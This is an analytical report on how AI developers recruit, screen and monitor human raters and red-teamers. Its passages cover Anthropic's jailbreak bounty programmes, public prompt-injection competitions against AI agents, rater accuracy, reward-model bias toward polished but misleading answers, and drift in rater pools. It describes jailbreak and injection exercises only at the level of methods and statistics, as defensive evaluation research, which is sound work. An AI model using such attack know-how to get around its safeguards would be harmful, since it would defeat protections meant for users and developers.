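Reducing the scale to yes or no raises agreement between raters because ratings of 3 and 4 no longer count as a disagreement. Leaving out the attacker's ratings raises it a little more, perhaps because attackers judge the reply against what they were trying to get. Ganguli and colleagues describe the agreement as poor to fair.

Disagreement on this scale makes it harder to tell good red-teamers from bad ones. Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. If judges do the same, every attack either succeeds or fails, and judges make independent mistakes, then a kappa of 0.49 implies that each judge is right about 87% of the time. A red-teamer who actually succeeds in 10% of attacks would then appear to succeed in about 21%, and one who succeeds in 40% would appear to succeed in about 43%. The gap between them would shrink from 30 percentage points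 to 22, and someone who never succeeds would still appear to do so 13% of the time.

Kappa also doesn't measure whether the judges knew enough to assess an attack. Some workers asked for dangerous chemical or weapons information, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure the workers could tell whether the reply was correct. Judges without the relevant training might all count a confident but useless answer as a success. The team suggested bringing in specialist organisations and letting workers flag attacks that needed an expert to assess.

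### Selection by application

By 2025, Anthropic was choosing red-teamers much more carefully. It invited 405 people to the programme that *Constitutional Classifiers* describes, all but six of them from a pool of 800 applicants. Applicants described their experience of attacking AI systems and answered open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic admitted the highest scorers, and also considered how much time people had. The group included academics, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers, but most had attacked language models before.

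Grading applicants for ethics makes sense because a successful participant would know how to get dangerous information out of the model. But ethics is also the easiest of the three qualities to fake, since a dishonest applicant knows what an ethical answer looks like. Written answers are probably better evidence of skill, although they favour people who can explain what they do.

About 183 people, or 45% of those invited, became active participants, which Anthropic defined as making at least 15 queries and having the safeguards block at least three. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400), based on self-reported hours. That is about 26 hours per active participant, if active participants did nearly all the work.

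The participants submitted 113 reports, of which Anthropic analysed 85 after removing those that were off target or superseded. None answered all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. The best participant matched that model's detail on six questions, counting all their reports together.

*Constitutional Classifiers* gives the application scores of the people invited and the best result of each person who submitted reports. It gives these as separate distributions, which don't show whether people with higher scores did better. Comparing each participant's score with their result would help, but it would probably understate how useful the scores were, because people with low scores never took part. If scores correlated at 0.5 with success among all applicants, and both followed a bell curve, the correlation among the top-scoring half would be only about 0.33.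 Admitting a few low scorers at random would give a better test of the scores.

The measure of success would also need care. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the answers covered according to an automatic grader. It found that many of the highest-scoring reports owed their scores more to exploiting the grader than to defeating the safeguards. A screening score that predicted who earned the most might therefore have identified people who were good at satisfying the grader.

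### Counting only real attackers

Some participants will use their access to a model for things other than red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes later rounds of the programme, in which Anthropic compared safeguards by the number of serious faults that participants found per thousand queries. A serious fault was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Ordinary use would add queries but no faults, making the safeguards look stronger than they were. Anthropic therefore counted queries only from users whose refusal rate, the share of their queries that the safeguards blocked, was above 5%.

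This threshold should separate attackers from other users fairly well. The safeguards refused 0.04% to 0.07% of traffic in normal use, so someone would have to trigger them around 100 times as often as usual to meet the threshold. The older rule of three blocks in at least 15 queries was much weaker. The 2025 safeguards refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so almost anyone who made 15 queries would have been blocked three times, even if they weren't attacking.

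The 5% rule has a weakness because it uses the safeguards under test to decide who is testing them. A very skilled attacker who rarely triggers a refusal would look like an ordinary user, so their queries would not be counted. Stricter safeguards would also push more people above 5%, so the rule could select somewhat different groups for different systems. Leaving out a real attacker's queries at least errs on the side of caution, as long as Anthropic still counts any faults that person finds.

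Participants found 13 faults in 695,000 queries against the older safeguards and 2 in 226,000 against a newer design, so the rate roughly halved. But if both systems were equally robust and each query had the same small chance of success, the newer one would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. One strong participant joining or leaving could also have changed the result.

Anthropic also replaced credits for using its models with access to one particular model, partly to prevent misuse, which presumably made the programme less attractive to people who wanted free access. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted money from partial successes to universal jailbreaks. That should encourage people to spend longer on one difficult fault, though it may discourage people who can't afford to risk weeks of unpaid work.

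### Crowds, experts and open competitions

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, five at four AI companies and one at the DEF CON conference. Crowds usually worked under time limits and concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Invited experts pursued different risks in more detail. Expertise may not fully explain this difference, because the experts also generally had more time and computing power, and some could use versions of the model without safeguards.

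For some harms, the relevant expertise is personal experience, so developers can recruit people from the affected group. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) did this with 20 participants.

Open competitions instead admit large numbers of people and use their results to identify who is good. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that attracted almost 2,000 participants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one with 464 participants and a $40,000 prize pool. Both tested AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as sending emails or editing files. The table compares the two competitions with Anthropic's early crowd.

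| Exercise | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | 120 | About 35%, by workers' own ratings |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 900 | Over 62,000 (3.4%) |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 8,648 (3.2%) |

Competitors attacked newer models, had to achieve specific harmful results, and did not grade themselves, so their lower success rates don't mean that they were worse than crowdworkers.

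Concentration is also a problem in competitions. Dziemian and colleagues report that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Unlike Anthropic's crowdworkers, participants could also choose which models to attack. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, which should have prevented choices based on reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not clearly have higher or lower success rates. Differences in the number of attackers therefore probably did not affect the results much, but the most skilled participants could still have spent more of their time on some models than on others.

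*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest with 11 set challenges, where results were more evenly spread among active players. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active. More than half of the active players solved at least 10 challenges, and a third solved all 11. Limiting the number of challenges stops anyone from getting far ahead, and it meant the contest could not rank the top third by the number they solved.

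Time to a first success may distinguish people better. In the same contest, 39 players solved their first challenge within an hour, while 68 took more than a day. The paper interprets this as a divide between experienced practitioners and newcomers. But the clock started when the contest opened, so an expert who joined on the second day would look like a newcomer.

A competition can serve as a recruitment test if many people attempt the same tasks, because their results can then be compared in a way that ordinary red-teaming doesn't allow. The winners will still have been partly lucky. Dziemian and colleagues tested each attack once during the competition, and when they later repeated successful attacks on the same model, some failed. The top few will probably do somewhat worse once a developer hires them, for the same reason that raters do worse after passing a qualification test.

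A second, independently recruited group can help show whether the first one missed much. If one group finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second group found half of the first group's faults. If it also found half of all faults, there are about 30 in total. The groups have found 25 between them, so about five remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. In red-teaming, it will usually underestimate the total, because both groups tend to find the easy faults, and it does not account for faults that neither group has the skill to find.

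### How instructions change the result

A red-teamer's results also depend on what the organisers ask for. Feffer and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI attacker, to keep the attacker's skill constant while the instructions changed. They took instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers, including Anthropic's early one, and adapted them to three kinds of harm at three levels of precision, which produced 45 sets. The AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set and used them against five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

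| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Examples of harm | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Precision about the harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the success rate nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

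The findings about examples and definitions are the least secure. Feffer and colleagues compared instructions that already had these features with instructions that didn't, rather than adding or removing the features themselves. They had only five original sets, so the differences could come from something else in the wording. Human red-teamers may also respond differently, since people can skim long instructions, ask questions, or ignore examples they find boring. The general effect of instructions seems more secure, because the main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a more advanced model as the attacker and, separately, as the target.

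Differences of this size could easily change a ranking of red-teamers. A recruit who scores 22% with worked examples may be no better than one who scores 14% without them. To compare recruits, developers should give them the same instructions and targets, then some free time to look for faults that a standard test would miss.

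## Selecting people for engagement instead of accuracy

Some developers choose raters for how much and how willingly they take part, without measuring how often their judgements are right. Engagement is easy to observe because counting finished tasks or reading a few conversations doesn't require an answer key. Few projects have checked whether engaged raters also judge accurately.

### Anthropic's select workers

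*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case. Crowdworkers wrote messages to an Anthropic language model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply in the helpfulness task and the more harmful one in the red-teaming task.

The team conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting discussions with the model would also be better judges of its replies. So it spot-checked workers' writing, which it found simpler and more intuitive than measuring the quality of their choices. It started with Mechanical Turk master workers in the United States because it had seen considerably worse work in spot checks of the platform's general and international pools, though it didn't compare the pools systematically.

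The team then picked out the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. It judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, and kept a list of "select" workers for the rest of the project. These workers could raise problems in a Slack channel. For example, when they pointed out that one kind of model replied slowly, the team raised their pay. The team vetted Upwork freelancers in a similar, light way and banned a few people whose data were very poor, but it did not filter anyone on agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

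Bai and colleagues also expected diverse data to be very valuable, and hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking. But this crowd was fairly small. If 20 people each contribute 4% of a dataset and many others share the rest, that is equivalent to at most 31 people contributing equally, by a standard measure of concentration (one divided by the sum of the squared shares). The project collected about 162,000 comparisons, so if those 20 people's combined 80% share held throughout, each made around 6,500 choices.

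When the team later compared the workers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time on average, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. The workers' accuracy would be 63% if the researchers were always right, or about 75% if both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes.

### How a model can outdo its raters

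Anthropic trained a preference model (also called a reward model) to predict the workers' choices. On about 320 comparisons, the largest version agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Bai and colleagues suspected that these comparisons were a poor sample, because the model's accuracy in predicting workers' choices was several percentage points lower on them than on the full test set. The model's slight lead could also be due to chance, since an agreement rate of 63% on 320 comparisons has a margin of error of about 5 points.

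Other results are similar. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's preference models scored 86%, while another research group had reported an average of 75% for people. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own lives, had 468 Prolific workers assess 900 responses, with about five workers per response. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.58 between the scores from OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average, but only 0.32 between individual workers' scores and the average of the other workers.

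Averaging can explain how a model does better than the people whose choices it learned from. Suppose 60% of workers would choose the better of two replies. One worker is then wrong 40% of the time, but the majority of 101 independent workers is wrong only about 2% of the time. Random mistakes also largely cancel out when a preference model learns from thousands of comparable choices.

Averaging makes ratings less accurate when most workers share a bias. If 60% of them prefer the worse reply because it looks well sourced, the majority of 101 workers will choose it 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single worker.

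Anthropic's workers seem to have had this kind of bias. They often preferred replies with broken links, though clicking on a link would have exposed the problem. The team had told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

The preference model made similar mistakes. On the separate test, it was confidently wrong about three examples, and in each it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In one, it strongly favoured an explanation of American presidential elections that gave the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538). People had written these bad answers, and the model was trained only on model-written text, which may explain the errors. But raters who reward good writing without checking facts would teach a model to make the same mistake. Choosing raters for how well they write might make this worse,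 although nobody has tested that.

Developers can cancel some biases through task design. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) found that labels from a large crowd depended on fatigue, the time of day, anchoring on earlier information, and a preference for whatever appeared on the left. Shuffling the positions of two replies turns the preference for the left into random noise, which averaging removes. Shuffling doesn't correct a preference for replies with links, because the links move with the reply.

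### What the 63% can be compared with

Bai and colleagues contrast their 63% agreement between Anthropic's workers and researchers with higher figures from OpenAI's projects. A direct comparison is misleading because the 72.6% and 77.3% in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* are rates of agreement between labelers. Anthropic also let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so some of the disagreement may reflect different values instead of mistakes.

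Agreement between raters also depends on what they are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained a model on separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. When crowdworkers were asked for one overall preference instead, they agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Separate judgements also increased their agreement with the researchers. To give an overall preference, each rater has to decide how much safety matters relative to helpfulness, and raters can differ on that even if they see the same strengths and faults in both replies.

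Agreement also depends on the gap in quality between the replies. If a reward model scores one reply 1 point higher than another, about 73% of raters should prefer it, so two independent raters will agree 61% of the time. With a gap of 2 points, they will agree 79% of the time. Anthropic dropped comparisons for which a worker expressed only the weakest preference, which probably removed some close calls and raised agreement a little.

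Anthropic could not measure what its method gained or lost because it had no second group, selected on accuracy, working on the same comparisons. The workforce also changed during the project, which makes comparisons over time harder. Correlating the 20 workers' writing with their accuracy would not have answered the question either, because with 20 people an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.72.

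### How much a proxy can gain

A proxy is something a developer measures in place of what it really wants to know. The benefit of selecting on one depends on the correlation between the two. If engagement and accuracy both follow a normal distribution, the 10% of people with the highest engagement average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on engagement. Their advantage in accuracy is smaller:

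gain in mean accuracy = correlation × 1.755 standard deviations

At a correlation of 0.2, the gain is 0.35 standard deviations, and at 0.6 it is 1.05. The table converts these gains into accuracy for a pool whose members are right 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The last column gives the length of a direct test of judgement that would predict accuracy equally well.

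| Correlation between engagement and accuracy | Gain in standard deviations | Mean accuracy of the top 10% on engagement | Share of them below the pool's average accuracy | Equivalent test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 72.8% | 36% | 1 or 2 questions |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 75.6% | 23% | About 6 questions |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 78.4% | 10% | About 18 questions |

If engagement correlates with accuracy at 0.2, selecting people for engagement is about as good as asking each candidate one or two questions with known answers. To match a 20-question test, the correlation would have to be about 0.6, which seems unlikely when engagement is judged from an impression of someone's writing.

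Stricter selection doesn't make up for a weak proxy. The top 1% of people on engagement average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so if engagement has a correlation of 0.2 with accuracy, they average only 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy. Selecting the top 10% on a proxy with a correlation of 0.4 would raise average accuracy more and leave ten times as many people to hire.

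The calculation also assumes that the relationship between engagement and accuracy holds at every level of engagement. This may not be true when engagement is measured by volume of work. People who do a moderate amount may be more careful than those who try one task and leave, but the few who do an enormous amount may be rushing.

### Approval rates

Developers who recruit on Mechanical Turk often rely on records of workers' past work. According to *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a study of how researchers use the platform, most require an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 100 completed tasks.

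An older experiment tested nearly the same rule against known answers. In *An Analysis of Human Factors and Label Accuracy in Crowdsourcing Relevance Judgments*, Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling paid workers to judge whether pages from old books were relevant to a search topic. The eight batches of work varied in pay, pages per task, and whether workers had to meet the rule. They also used a spam filter to reject unreliable work.

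| | Open to all | 95% approval and over 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy of workers | 52% | 63% |
| Accuracy of all labels | 48% | 64% |
| Accuracy of labels after the spam filter | 60% | 66% |

The rule clearly helped, but much of its benefit to the labels disappeared once the spam filter removed the worst work. Workers chose which batches to join, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

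The filter worked much less well on people with a good record. In the open batches, 78% of the labels it removed were wrong. In the batches restricted to people with a good record, only 47% were wrong, so it removed more correct labels than incorrect ones. A second screen can therefore do more harm than good when the pool has already passed an effective one.

The 95% rule seems to have stopped working since then. Shimoni and Axelrod found in 2024 that it made no significant difference to the consistency of people's answers (see the section on attention checks). They point to earlier evidence that almost all workers meet the threshold, possibly because clients rarely reject work. If nearly everyone passes, the rule can't separate good workers from bad ones.

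A higher approval threshold might still be useful. In a separate group of 24 master workers surveyed by Shimoni and Axelrod, the average reported approval rate was 99.67%. They suggest that requiring about 99.6% could improve data quality, but they didn't test this. Researchers have been slow to change their habits. Of 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk, two-thirds set no reputation requirement, almost a quarter used a threshold of about 95%, and only one required master workers.

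Another option is to use a pool that someone else has vetted by testing people directly. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) also reports that the 95% rule no longer works, and describes how CloudResearch assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers and blocked about 65,000 (39%). Some of its authors worked for CloudResearch, which benefits if researchers distrust approval rates.

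Vetting raters may not be enough when accuracy matters. For *VISJUDGE-BENCH*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used strict criteria to hire 603 CloudResearch workers to score charts and dashboards, and hid attention checks in the work. Three experts then reviewed the scores for all 3,090 images.

### Past tasks and minimum volumes

The number of tasks someone has completed shows experience with a platform, but it is only loosely related to skill at a new task. Close to 35% of Mechanical Turk workers have completed fewer than 100 tasks, according to *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, so the usual minimum of 100 excludes them before anyone has looked at their work.

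The people who do the most work on a project may be the most accurate or the least. Kazai and colleagues found that the average worker's accuracy did not differ significantly between tasks that paid 10 cents (55%) and 25 cents (58%). But accurate workers did a larger share of the tasks at 25 cents, so 60% of the labels were right, compared with 52% at 10 cents.

The worst batch paid 10 cents for ten pages and was open to everyone. Only 35% of its labels were right because a handful of poor workers did so much of the work, and rejecting unreliable work raised this to 59%. Choosing the most prolific people from that batch would have selected these poor workers. Anthropic ran less risk of this because it began with master workers and read some of what they wrote, but neither step checked the workers' choices between replies.

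Some recent projects combine minimum volumes with direct checks. Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026), in *MultiEmo-Bench*, built a test of how well AI models predict the emotions that images evoke. They wanted 20 people to label each of 10,344 images with every emotion they felt. Mechanical Turk workers needed at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95% to take part. To qualify for the main work, they then had to:

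- complete at least 10 qualification tasks
- make no mistakes on the verification questions, which asked about objects in the image
- give the same emotion in fewer than 80% of their submissions
- answer "none of the above" in fewer than 50%

Of 1,693 participants, 442 (26%) qualified. That total doesn't show how many people each rule removed, or whether requiring 5,000 past tasks worked better than requiring 100 would have.

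The minimum of 10 tasks has a clearer purpose than the minimum of 5,000, because it gives the researchers something to measure. Someone who has labelled two images may have passed every check by luck. However, the minimum conflicts with the rule against any mistakes, because a fixed limit on failures gets harsher as people do more work. If each task contained one check and a careful person passed each check 98% of the time, they would have an 82% chance of a perfect record after 10 tasks but only 36% after 50.

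During the main work, Chen and colleagues used a fairer rule, removing people who made errors in more than 5% of their submissions. They put each type of verification question in 20% of submissions. If no submission contained more than one type and the 5% refers to all submissions, a worker could fail one in eight checks without being removed.

The verification questions measure attention, since whether someone notices a dog in an image is weak evidence of the emotions it evokes in them. Testing attention is reasonable when a project has no correct answers to test against. The limit on "none of the above" is more questionable. It catches people who choose the quickest option, but it also removes anyone who feels little when looking at photographs, so the dataset may overstate how often images evoke emotion.

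In a later test, participants preferred the new labels to the images' original ones by 57% to 30%. All of them had passed the same screen, so this result doesn't settle the question.

### Speed, interest and writing quality

Very fast work is a sign of carelessness, but among people doing the task honestly, time is a weak guide to accuracy. Workers in Kazai and colleagues' experiment spent 39 seconds per page at the lower rate of pay and 49 at the higher one. After a spam filter removed unreliable work, the figures were 53 and 55 seconds. Most of the difference came from spammers rushing through the lower-paid batches. Kazai and colleagues add that time also depends on things like expertise, and a person who knows the subject may be both faster and more accurate.

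There is less evidence on whether people who enjoy a task do it better. The same workers answered questions about their motives and experience. Those whose work the researchers rejected mostly gave the middle answer when asked how interesting and how difficult the task was, and they rarely said they worked for fulfilment. They also claimed more knowledge of the topics than other workers did, so a developer who selected for stated expertise might have favoured the wrong group. But comparing rejected workers with the rest mostly separates spammers from honest workers, so it doesn't show that an honest worker who enjoys the task is more accurate than one who is bored.

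In surveys about genetic engineering by Koralesky and colleagues, the people who copied comments were also less consistent raters, which offers some support for judging people by their writing. In the first survey, the four questions about acceptance had factor loadings of 0.86 to 0.89 among people who wrote their own comments, and 0.48 to 0.64 among those who copied. A loading near 1 means answers to a question closely follow the attitude the questions have in common. The pattern was weaker for questions about trust, where the two groups' overall consistency did not differ significantly in two of the four surveys.

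These people were rating their own opinions, so the surveys could not measure accuracy. Telling original from copied writing is also much cruder than Anthropic's distinction between good and ordinary writing. Choosing people whose writing seems sophisticated could even favour the wrong people in a survey, since text copied from a reference site may well look more polished than an honest answer. Education would have been a poor guide too. In the first survey, 24% of people who reported a bachelor's degree had copied, compared with 2% of those who reported finishing only high school.

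Bad or copied writing therefore seems like a good reason to check someone's other work. There is much less reason to think that, among honest and competent people, the best writers will be the best judges.

### When engagement is the right criterion

Engagement is worth selecting for when it is part of what the developer needs. Anthropic used workers' messages as well as their choices, because its reinforcement learning drew on the prompts in the dataset. A worker who judged replies perfectly but asked for the same kind of recipe every day would have given the model little training on other requests. The variety and sophistication of workers' dialogues therefore directly measured how useful their messages were for training. The same is true of red-teaming if the developer considers the variety of a person's attacks as well as their number.

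Engagement also matters when a project collects personal preferences, which have no right answer. An engaged person has probably thought about the choice. But engaged participants may want different things from everyone else. For example, someone who enjoys long conversations with a chatbot may prefer longer replies than someone who wants a quick answer.

When a job includes both writing and judging, a developer can assign them to different people, choosing writers for variety and judges for accuracy. But the person who asked a question knows best what they wanted from the answer, so the developer could instead let engaged people do both and have someone else judge a sample of their comparisons again.

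That check takes the least time when a few people do most of the work. Researchers could have judged 100 comparisons from each of Anthropic's 20 prolific workers, enough to estimate each worker's agreement rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. At two minutes each, the 2,000 judgements would have taken 67 hours. Researchers would have judged little more than 1% of the comparisons in the dataset and tested the people who produced 80% of them.

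## How screens drift between rounds and populations

Rater drift is a change over time in who the raters are or in the standards they apply. Anthropic's pool of raters changed while the company was collecting its data, and most projects that last for months have the same problem. People leave, others join, and the models they judge get better. Drift makes it harder for developers to compare rounds. If raters preferred a new model 60% of the time in March and 65% in June, the increase could come from a change in the raters rather than an improvement in the model.

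When the agreement rate or a pass rate moves between two rounds, any of four changes could be responsible.

| What changed | Example | How to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pool | Newcomers replace experienced raters | Track each group separately |
| People's standards | Raters who are used to good replies mark average ones more harshly | Give the same people old items again |
| Knowledge of the screen | Raters recognise an attention check and pass it without reading anything else closely | Add a check in a format nobody has seen |
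| The items | Both replies now come from a strong model, so the choice is closer | Have current raters judge items from earlier rounds |

### When the people change

Suppose experienced raters agree with the researchers 80% of the time and newcomers 70%. If each group does half the work, average agreement is 75%. If the experienced raters' share falls to a fifth, the average falls to 72%, even though neither group's agreement rate has changed.

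The average can even fall while everyone improves. If feedback raised both groups by 2 points over the same period, the average would still drop from 75% to 74%, and the developer might conclude that the feedback had failed. Conversely, OpenAI fired its weakest labelers during its summarization project, which would raise the average without anyone getting better.

A developer who records which group each rater belongs to can split the change into two parts:

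change in average = Σ (change in group's share × its old rate) + Σ (group's new share × change in its rate)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix of people, and the second is the effect of changes within the groups. In the example with feedback, they are −3 and +2 points.

In the first survey by Koralesky and colleagues, 18% of Mechanical Turk workers copied their comments from online sources, compared with 35% in the fourth.

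| Age | Share of first survey | Copied | Share of fourth survey | Copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 or under | 12% | 14% | 11% | 54% |
| 25 to 40 | 41% | 24% | 39% | 24% |
| 41 or over | 47% | 14% | 50% | 39% |

The age mix barely changed, and applying the later copying rates to the earlier mix still gives 35%, so the change in age mix explains essentially none of the rise. The task also changed, so the rise doesn't prove that the workers got worse. The first survey asked how people understood the term "gene editing", while the fourth asked what questions came to mind about gene editing in animals.

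The split only works for groups the developer has recorded, so it is worth keeping each rater's start date, country, platform and device.

### Anchor items and how much they can detect

Anchor items are items of the same kind that a developer repeats in every round to detect changes in the raters. OpenAI used them in the summarization project because it kept sending labelers summaries from new models, which made the batches hard to compare. Most batches included some comparisons between the Reddit poster's own summary and one from the supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate human summaries. OpenAI found that the share of these comparisons in which labelers preferred the baseline's summary stayed roughly constant, within noise.

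How reassuring this is depends on the number of anchors. With 200 anchors in a round and a preference rate near 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The difference between two such rounds has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so an observed change must be at least about 9 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A true change of 9 points would be detected only about half the time.

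| Anchors per round | Smallest observed change that stands out | Real change needed for an 80% chance of noticing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 9.0 points | 12.8 points |
| 400 | 6.4 points | 9.1 points |
| 800 | 4.5 points | 6.4 points |
| 1,800 | 3.0 points | 4.3 points |

The developer would usually miss a 3-point shift, like the one newcomers caused in the earlier example, unless it collected thousands of ratings on anchors.

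After ten rounds, the developer can gain precision more cheaply by comparing the latest round with the earlier ones combined. This baseline of about 2,000 anchors lowers the detection threshold from 9 points to just under 7. Showing the same people the same pairs again helps more. If only 10% of their answers change between rounds, a net shift of about 4.4 points is detectable. Only people who stayed can take this test, so it measures changes in their standards and not the effects of turnover. They may also remember their earlier choices, so the gap between rounds should be long.

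The overall preference rate on anchors can hide large changes in rater quality. If a fifth of the raters started clicking at random, a 70% preference rate would fall only to 66%, and a 50% rate wouldn't change. Some raters may also become stricter about accuracy while others become stricter about style, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Comparing individual answers or agreement on the anchors would reveal more than comparing preference rates.

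The anchor also has to stay the same. OpenAI's training data include comparisons of human summaries with four successive baseline models. A better baseline would beat the human summaries more often even if labelers' standards stayed constant, and its improvement could also hide a real change in the labelers. Reusing a fixed set of stored outputs avoids this.

### When the models improve

Any group of raters will disagree more when the choices are close. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest summary comparisons, where one summary came from the baseline model and the other from a person. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, where both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. If a project moved from the easiest comparisons to the hardest, agreement could fall by 15 percentage points with no change in its raters.

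Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested how well a preference model predicted workers' choices. It was right 74% of the time on replies from Anthropic's early model, 70% on replies that an earlier preference model had picked as the best of several, and 67% on replies from the latest models. Bai and colleagues infer that better replies are harder to tell apart. This is plausible, but careless workers could produce the same figures. Accuracy would also have fallen from 74% to 67% if workers had chosen at random in 29% of the comparisons between the latest models' replies.

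The same problem affects the team's main claim about "online" training. For about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its models roughly weekly on fresh comparisons of the newest models' replies. Workers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained only on older data. But Bai and colleagues caution that the workforce was not fixed and that its quality probably improved as the project went on. The assistant may therefore have improved partly because the labels were better, and not only because the replies were newer. (They also mention a possible effect in the other direction. The team discouraged repetition, so experienced workers may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations.)

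In a controlled experiment, they trained two assistants with the same settings. One used about 44,000 early comparisons. The other used the same number, drawn equally from the early data, the best-of-several data and the online data. Workers preferred the second assistant. Neither the amount of data nor the training settings can explain the improvement, but a change in the workforce could, since two-thirds of the second dataset came from later in the project.

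Anthropic could have separated the two explanations by having the later workers relabel the early comparisons, then training a third assistant on the new labels. If that assistant did as well as the one trained on mixed data, better labels would be the likely cause.

Workers' expectations may also have changed. Anthropic summarised their preferences as Elo scores, on which a 100-point gap means that workers prefer the better model 64% of the time. The gaps between some of its older models were smaller than in a previous experiment. Bai and colleagues mainly attribute this to a change in how the models generated text, but add that the workers or their expectations may have changed, since workers had mostly been talking to better models. Someone used to good replies may see two mediocre ones as equally poor.

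A general way to separate people from items is to have later raters judge some early items. Here is an invented example, using agreement with the researchers:

| | Early items | Later items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early raters | 75% | Not needed |
| Later raters | 71% | 64% |

The developer needs the 71% to attribute 4 points of the 11-point fall to the raters and 7 to the items. The early raters, many of whom will have left, don't have to come back. But the researchers' own answers must stay fixed, because their standards could drift too.

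### Checks that people learn

A rater who is new to a project may have seen its attention checks before. Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), in *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, found that workers were likely to take part in several related experiments. They recommend using the platform's more advanced features to control who can join each study.

Experience may make people more attentive, or it may only teach them to recognize attention checks. Two psychologists tried to distinguish these effects in three online experiments in 2013 and 2014, comparing Mechanical Turk workers with undergraduates who also worked unsupervised. The workers all had approval rates of at least 95% and at least 100 approved tasks.

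| Check | Workers who passed | Students who passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A familiar question about sports, with an instruction hidden in a long text | 95% | 39% |
| A new question about personality, in the same format | 96% | 26% |
| A short introduction with one sentence telling people to tick the first two options in the next question | 26% | 2% |

The second check was meant to rule out memory, but workers could still have recognised the long text and the box for a typed answer. The third had neither, and workers still did much better than students. In a version of the soda experiment, which doesn't look like a check, the resort also raised the price workers would pay much more clearly than it did for students. So the workers do seem to have read more carefully.

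The fall from 96% to 26% may matter more to a developer. Almost all workers recruited under the same rules passed one check, but about three-quarters missed the instruction in the third. The third check was evidently harder, since students also did worse on it, but workers' familiarity with some check formats could have widened the gap. Either way, a developer who replaces one check with another can't treat the two pass rates as a trend.

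To test whether raters have learned a check, a developer could randomly give each rater either that check or a new one that newcomers find equally hard. If experienced raters pass the old check much more often than the new one, they have probably learned it.

People can also learn which answers get them into a study. *Character Misrepresentation by Amazon Turk Workers*, by Wessling, Huber and Netzer, addresses false claims made to qualify for studies. Such claims do the most damage when a project needs people with a rare trait. Suppose 2% of a pool are chemists. People have no reason to lie about this if they don't know that the project wants chemists. But if 5% of the non-chemists learn to claim a chemistry degree, 71% of the people who pass the question will be impostors, even though the question hasn't changed and most of the pool is still honest.

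### The decline of Mechanical Turk data

Older comparisons often favoured Mechanical Turk. In *Online panels in social science research*, 90% of Mechanical Turk workers who passed an initial screener also passed all four attention checks, compared with 78% on Prime Panels, a service that draws on several market-research panels.

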